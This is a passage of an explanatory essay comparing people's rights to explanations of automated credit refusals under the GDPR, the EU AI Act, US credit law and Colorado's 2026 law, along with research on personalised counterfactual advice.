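The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. For example, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a level 4 answer. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should be able to understand both which of her data the agency used and how it used them.

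The words "actually applied" are the most valuable part of the ruling because they require the explanation to match how the decision was made. A bank that cited "employment stability" without using it would break the rule. CK was also entitled to an explanation of why the score she had seen differed from the one used in the refusal.

The suggested counterfactual is less suited to contesting a decision. The bank in the invented case could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved a $6,000 loan, and leave out the missed payment. The Court of Justice partly addresses this by pointing out that people have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation.

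A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This arrangement is sensible because somebody independent, rather than the company, decides whether the secrecy is justified and can check whether the explanation is true. But it can be slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the ruling in 2025, and the Viennese court still had to apply it to her case.

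The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency may therefore owe an explanation even though the lender sends the refusal.

### Whether a decision-flow summary satisfies Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills the gap when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. Someone significantly affected by the decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.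 Critical infrastructure is excluded, so a household that lost its water because a model stopped a pump would have no claim under Article 86.

Suppose a loan officer sees the model's 14% and then refuses the loan. The bank could send this decision-flow summary:

1. Our software combined your application with your credit record.
2. A model estimated the chance that you would not repay.
3. The estimate was above our limit.
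4. A loan officer reviewed the estimate and refused the application.

This is a good start on the process question of what role the system played. It would be better if the applicant also learned whether the officer looked at anything besides the estimate and could have overruled it.

The summary is much weaker on the main elements of the decision, because every refused applicant could receive the same four sentences. It would probably also need at least the main reasons for this refusal. The Act doesn't define "main elements", so a bank might argue that they are the estimate, the limit and the officer's review. But according to one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant can't contest a refusal using a text that contains nothing about her own case. The Court of Justice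 interpreted similarly vague words in the GDPR by asking what the explanation was for, and it would probably do the same here.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. Under the original timetable, most of the rules on high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay because national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

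However, Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not in the chapter that defines high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. A refused applicant could therefore argue that her right to an explanation was never postponed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, describes the delay as applying to the provisions that define the legal framework for such systems. If those provisions don't apply yet, Article 86 may not cover any systems yet either. Unless a court or the Commission confirms an earlier date, an applicant would be wise not to count on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

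Some people may have to wait longer because the Act also has a grace period, which can exempt systems already in use, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The GDPR right applies in the meantime. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

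### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give an applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell her she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. The four-step summary above would therefore not meet the US requirement, whether a model or a person made the decision.

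The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give only reasons they actually considered, which is close to the European court's "actually applied". It requires less in other respects. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

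Lenders have some freedom over which reasons to give. The commentary allows them to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman is 10 points short on debt and 7 short on income compared with people who only just qualified, but 8 short on debt and 10 short on income compared with all applicants. The main reason the lender gave her would be debt under the first method and income under the second. Neither would be false, but she couldn't tell which comparison the lender used. The Shapley attributions for the pump also depended on the choice of baseline.

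The bank would have to list the missed payment if it was a principal reason for its decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. These rules would help her contest the decision more than they would help her get a different one next time, because the bank wouldn't have to tell her that an extra $400 a month would be enough.

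In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stating that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lawyer should check the status of either circular before citing it. Applicants are owed specific reasons even if the circulars were withdrawn, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

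### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, was signed on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. With some exemptions, it covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services.

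Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review, which the organisation has to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

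The 2024 law would have required a statement of the reasons for the decision. The new law does not explicitly require this, so a decision-flow summary may come close to meeting the requirements for its first notice. The person who carries out the review must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but the person asking for the review has no express right to that information, so she may have to argue against a decision without knowing what it was based on.

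Losing the old rule would matter less for someone refused a loan than for someone refused a job, because federal law still requires lenders to give specific reasons. A bank can send a single notice if it meets both the federal and the Colorado requirements.

The standard for human review is better. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Experiments on reliance suggest that the last requirement is hard to meet. Looking at primary evidence, such as the applicant's own bank statements, should help because it gives the reviewer an independent check on the system's output.

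Colorado lets a company withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something. In the EU, the company would first have to submit them to a court or regulator. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he or she considers correction possible.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado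 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

The table compares what the woman could get under each law. The levels are a rough judgement.

| Law | What she could get | Level of depth | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
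| GDPR | How the system used her data, her data itself, and human intervention | 3, and often 4 | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2, and probably 3 | Safest to assume 2 December 2027 |
| US federal credit law | The principal reasons, and the agency behind any credit report | 3 | In force |
| Colorado | The system's role, types and sources of data, correction, and sometimes human review | 2 | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed |

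### Advice that an applicant can follow

None of these laws clearly entitles the applicant to advice on how to succeed next time. A counterfactual explanation could offer some. For example, "With $400 more a month, you would have been approved" is short, specific and true of the model, but she may not be able to earn that much more.

The usual formula for choosing a counterfactual finds the smallest change in the inputs, but doesn't measure how hard that change would be for a particular person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the formula matches what people want. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had refused them and chose between two ways to get approved. One was the smaller change by the usual formula. The other was easier according to weights the researchers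 had chosen for each kind of change.

The workers chose the researchers' option only 36% of the time. The researchers had guessed wrongly about what people would find easy, and the workers also disagreed with each other. One ranked changing jobs as easier than getting more education, and another ranked it as harder. A bank that guesses for its applicants could easily make the same mistake.

The main study therefore gave each participant personal weights. It involved 41 people, each of whom took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first interview, they chose between pairs of changes in 25 imaginary refusals, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change income, credit score, employment, education or loan amount. The effort of a set of changes was then:

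effort = Σ wᵢ × (size of change in i ÷ range of i)

Here wᵢ is the person's weight for item i, and dividing by the range makes dollars comparable with points on a credit score. Suppose monthly incomes span $8,000 and loans span $40,000. Without weights, earning $400 more counts as 0.05 and borrowing $4,000 less counts as 0.10, so the applicant is advised to earn more because that is the smaller change. For an applicant on a fixed salary, the weights might be 4 for income and 1 for the loan. Earning more then counts as 0.20 and borrowing less still counts as 0.10, so a smaller loan becomes the better advice. Someone who can work extra shifts but needs the whole $10,000 might have the opposite weights and should be advised to earn more.

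In the second interview, participants chose the option that suited their personal weights over the one with the smallest unweighted change 80.2% of the time. They also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One wouldn't consider any advice that required a credit score above 780, because reaching that would take years of punctual payments. Another couldn't see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job. Rounding the numbers made almost no difference, though the researchers had expected people to prefer "$5,500" to "$5,257.29".

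Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits into a model that predicts which change a person will prefer. They report that it predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84%), but with so few choices, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. They also built the model from the same interviews, and warn that it may fit those participants better than it fits other people.

The 80.2% result is stronger, but it measures what people prefer, not what they manage to do. The refusals were imaginary, so nobody had to find the extra income. The lending model also used only five inputs, and the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists. A bank can still apply the result without two hours of interviews, by asking the applicant which things she could change and by how much, then searching for a counterfactual within those limits.

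### When good advice goes out of date

Suppose the woman spends a year raising her income by $400 a month and applies again. In the meantime, the bank has lowered its limit from 10% to 8% because more borrowers are failing to repay. The model still estimates 9%, so the software refuses her again. The same could happen if the bank kept its limit but retrained the model. The original statement is still true of the system that first refused her, but the bank no longer uses that system.

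Colorado's law helps her a little. She can ask which version of the system the bank used, and developers must tell the bank about updates likely to affect the system's results. But nobody has to tell her about them, and a version number wouldn't show whether the advice still works.

A bank could leave a safety margin by recommending changes that bring the estimate down to 7%. The advice would then still work after small changes to the model or limit, but the applicant would have to do more, and some applicants would give up on a loan they could have had. The bank might do better to put an expiry date on the advice and promise to honour it until then. It would risk making some loans it would refuse under a newer model, so it would probably want to keep the period to a few months. If it won't make any promise, it should at least warn the applicant that the rules may change.

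### When advice hides grounds for a challenge

Advice that sticks to what an applicant can change is sometimes less useful for contesting a decision. The software that produces it has to exclude things she can't change, such as her age, her past payments or where she grew up, and these are often the best grounds for a challenge. For example, her lawyer could use the fact that the model would have approved the same application from someone ten years younger, even though she can't change her age.

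A program that looks for future changes would also treat the missed payment as unchangeable and recommend a smaller loan, so the mistake would stay on her record.

A bank could avoid this by running two searches on the same model. To advise the applicant, it would vary only what she has said she can change. To help her decide whether to challenge the decision, it would vary everything the model used, including what she can't change, and list each item that would have reversed the decision, with its source. The letter should put this list before the advice, so that she can check her record before she starts looking for another $400 a month.
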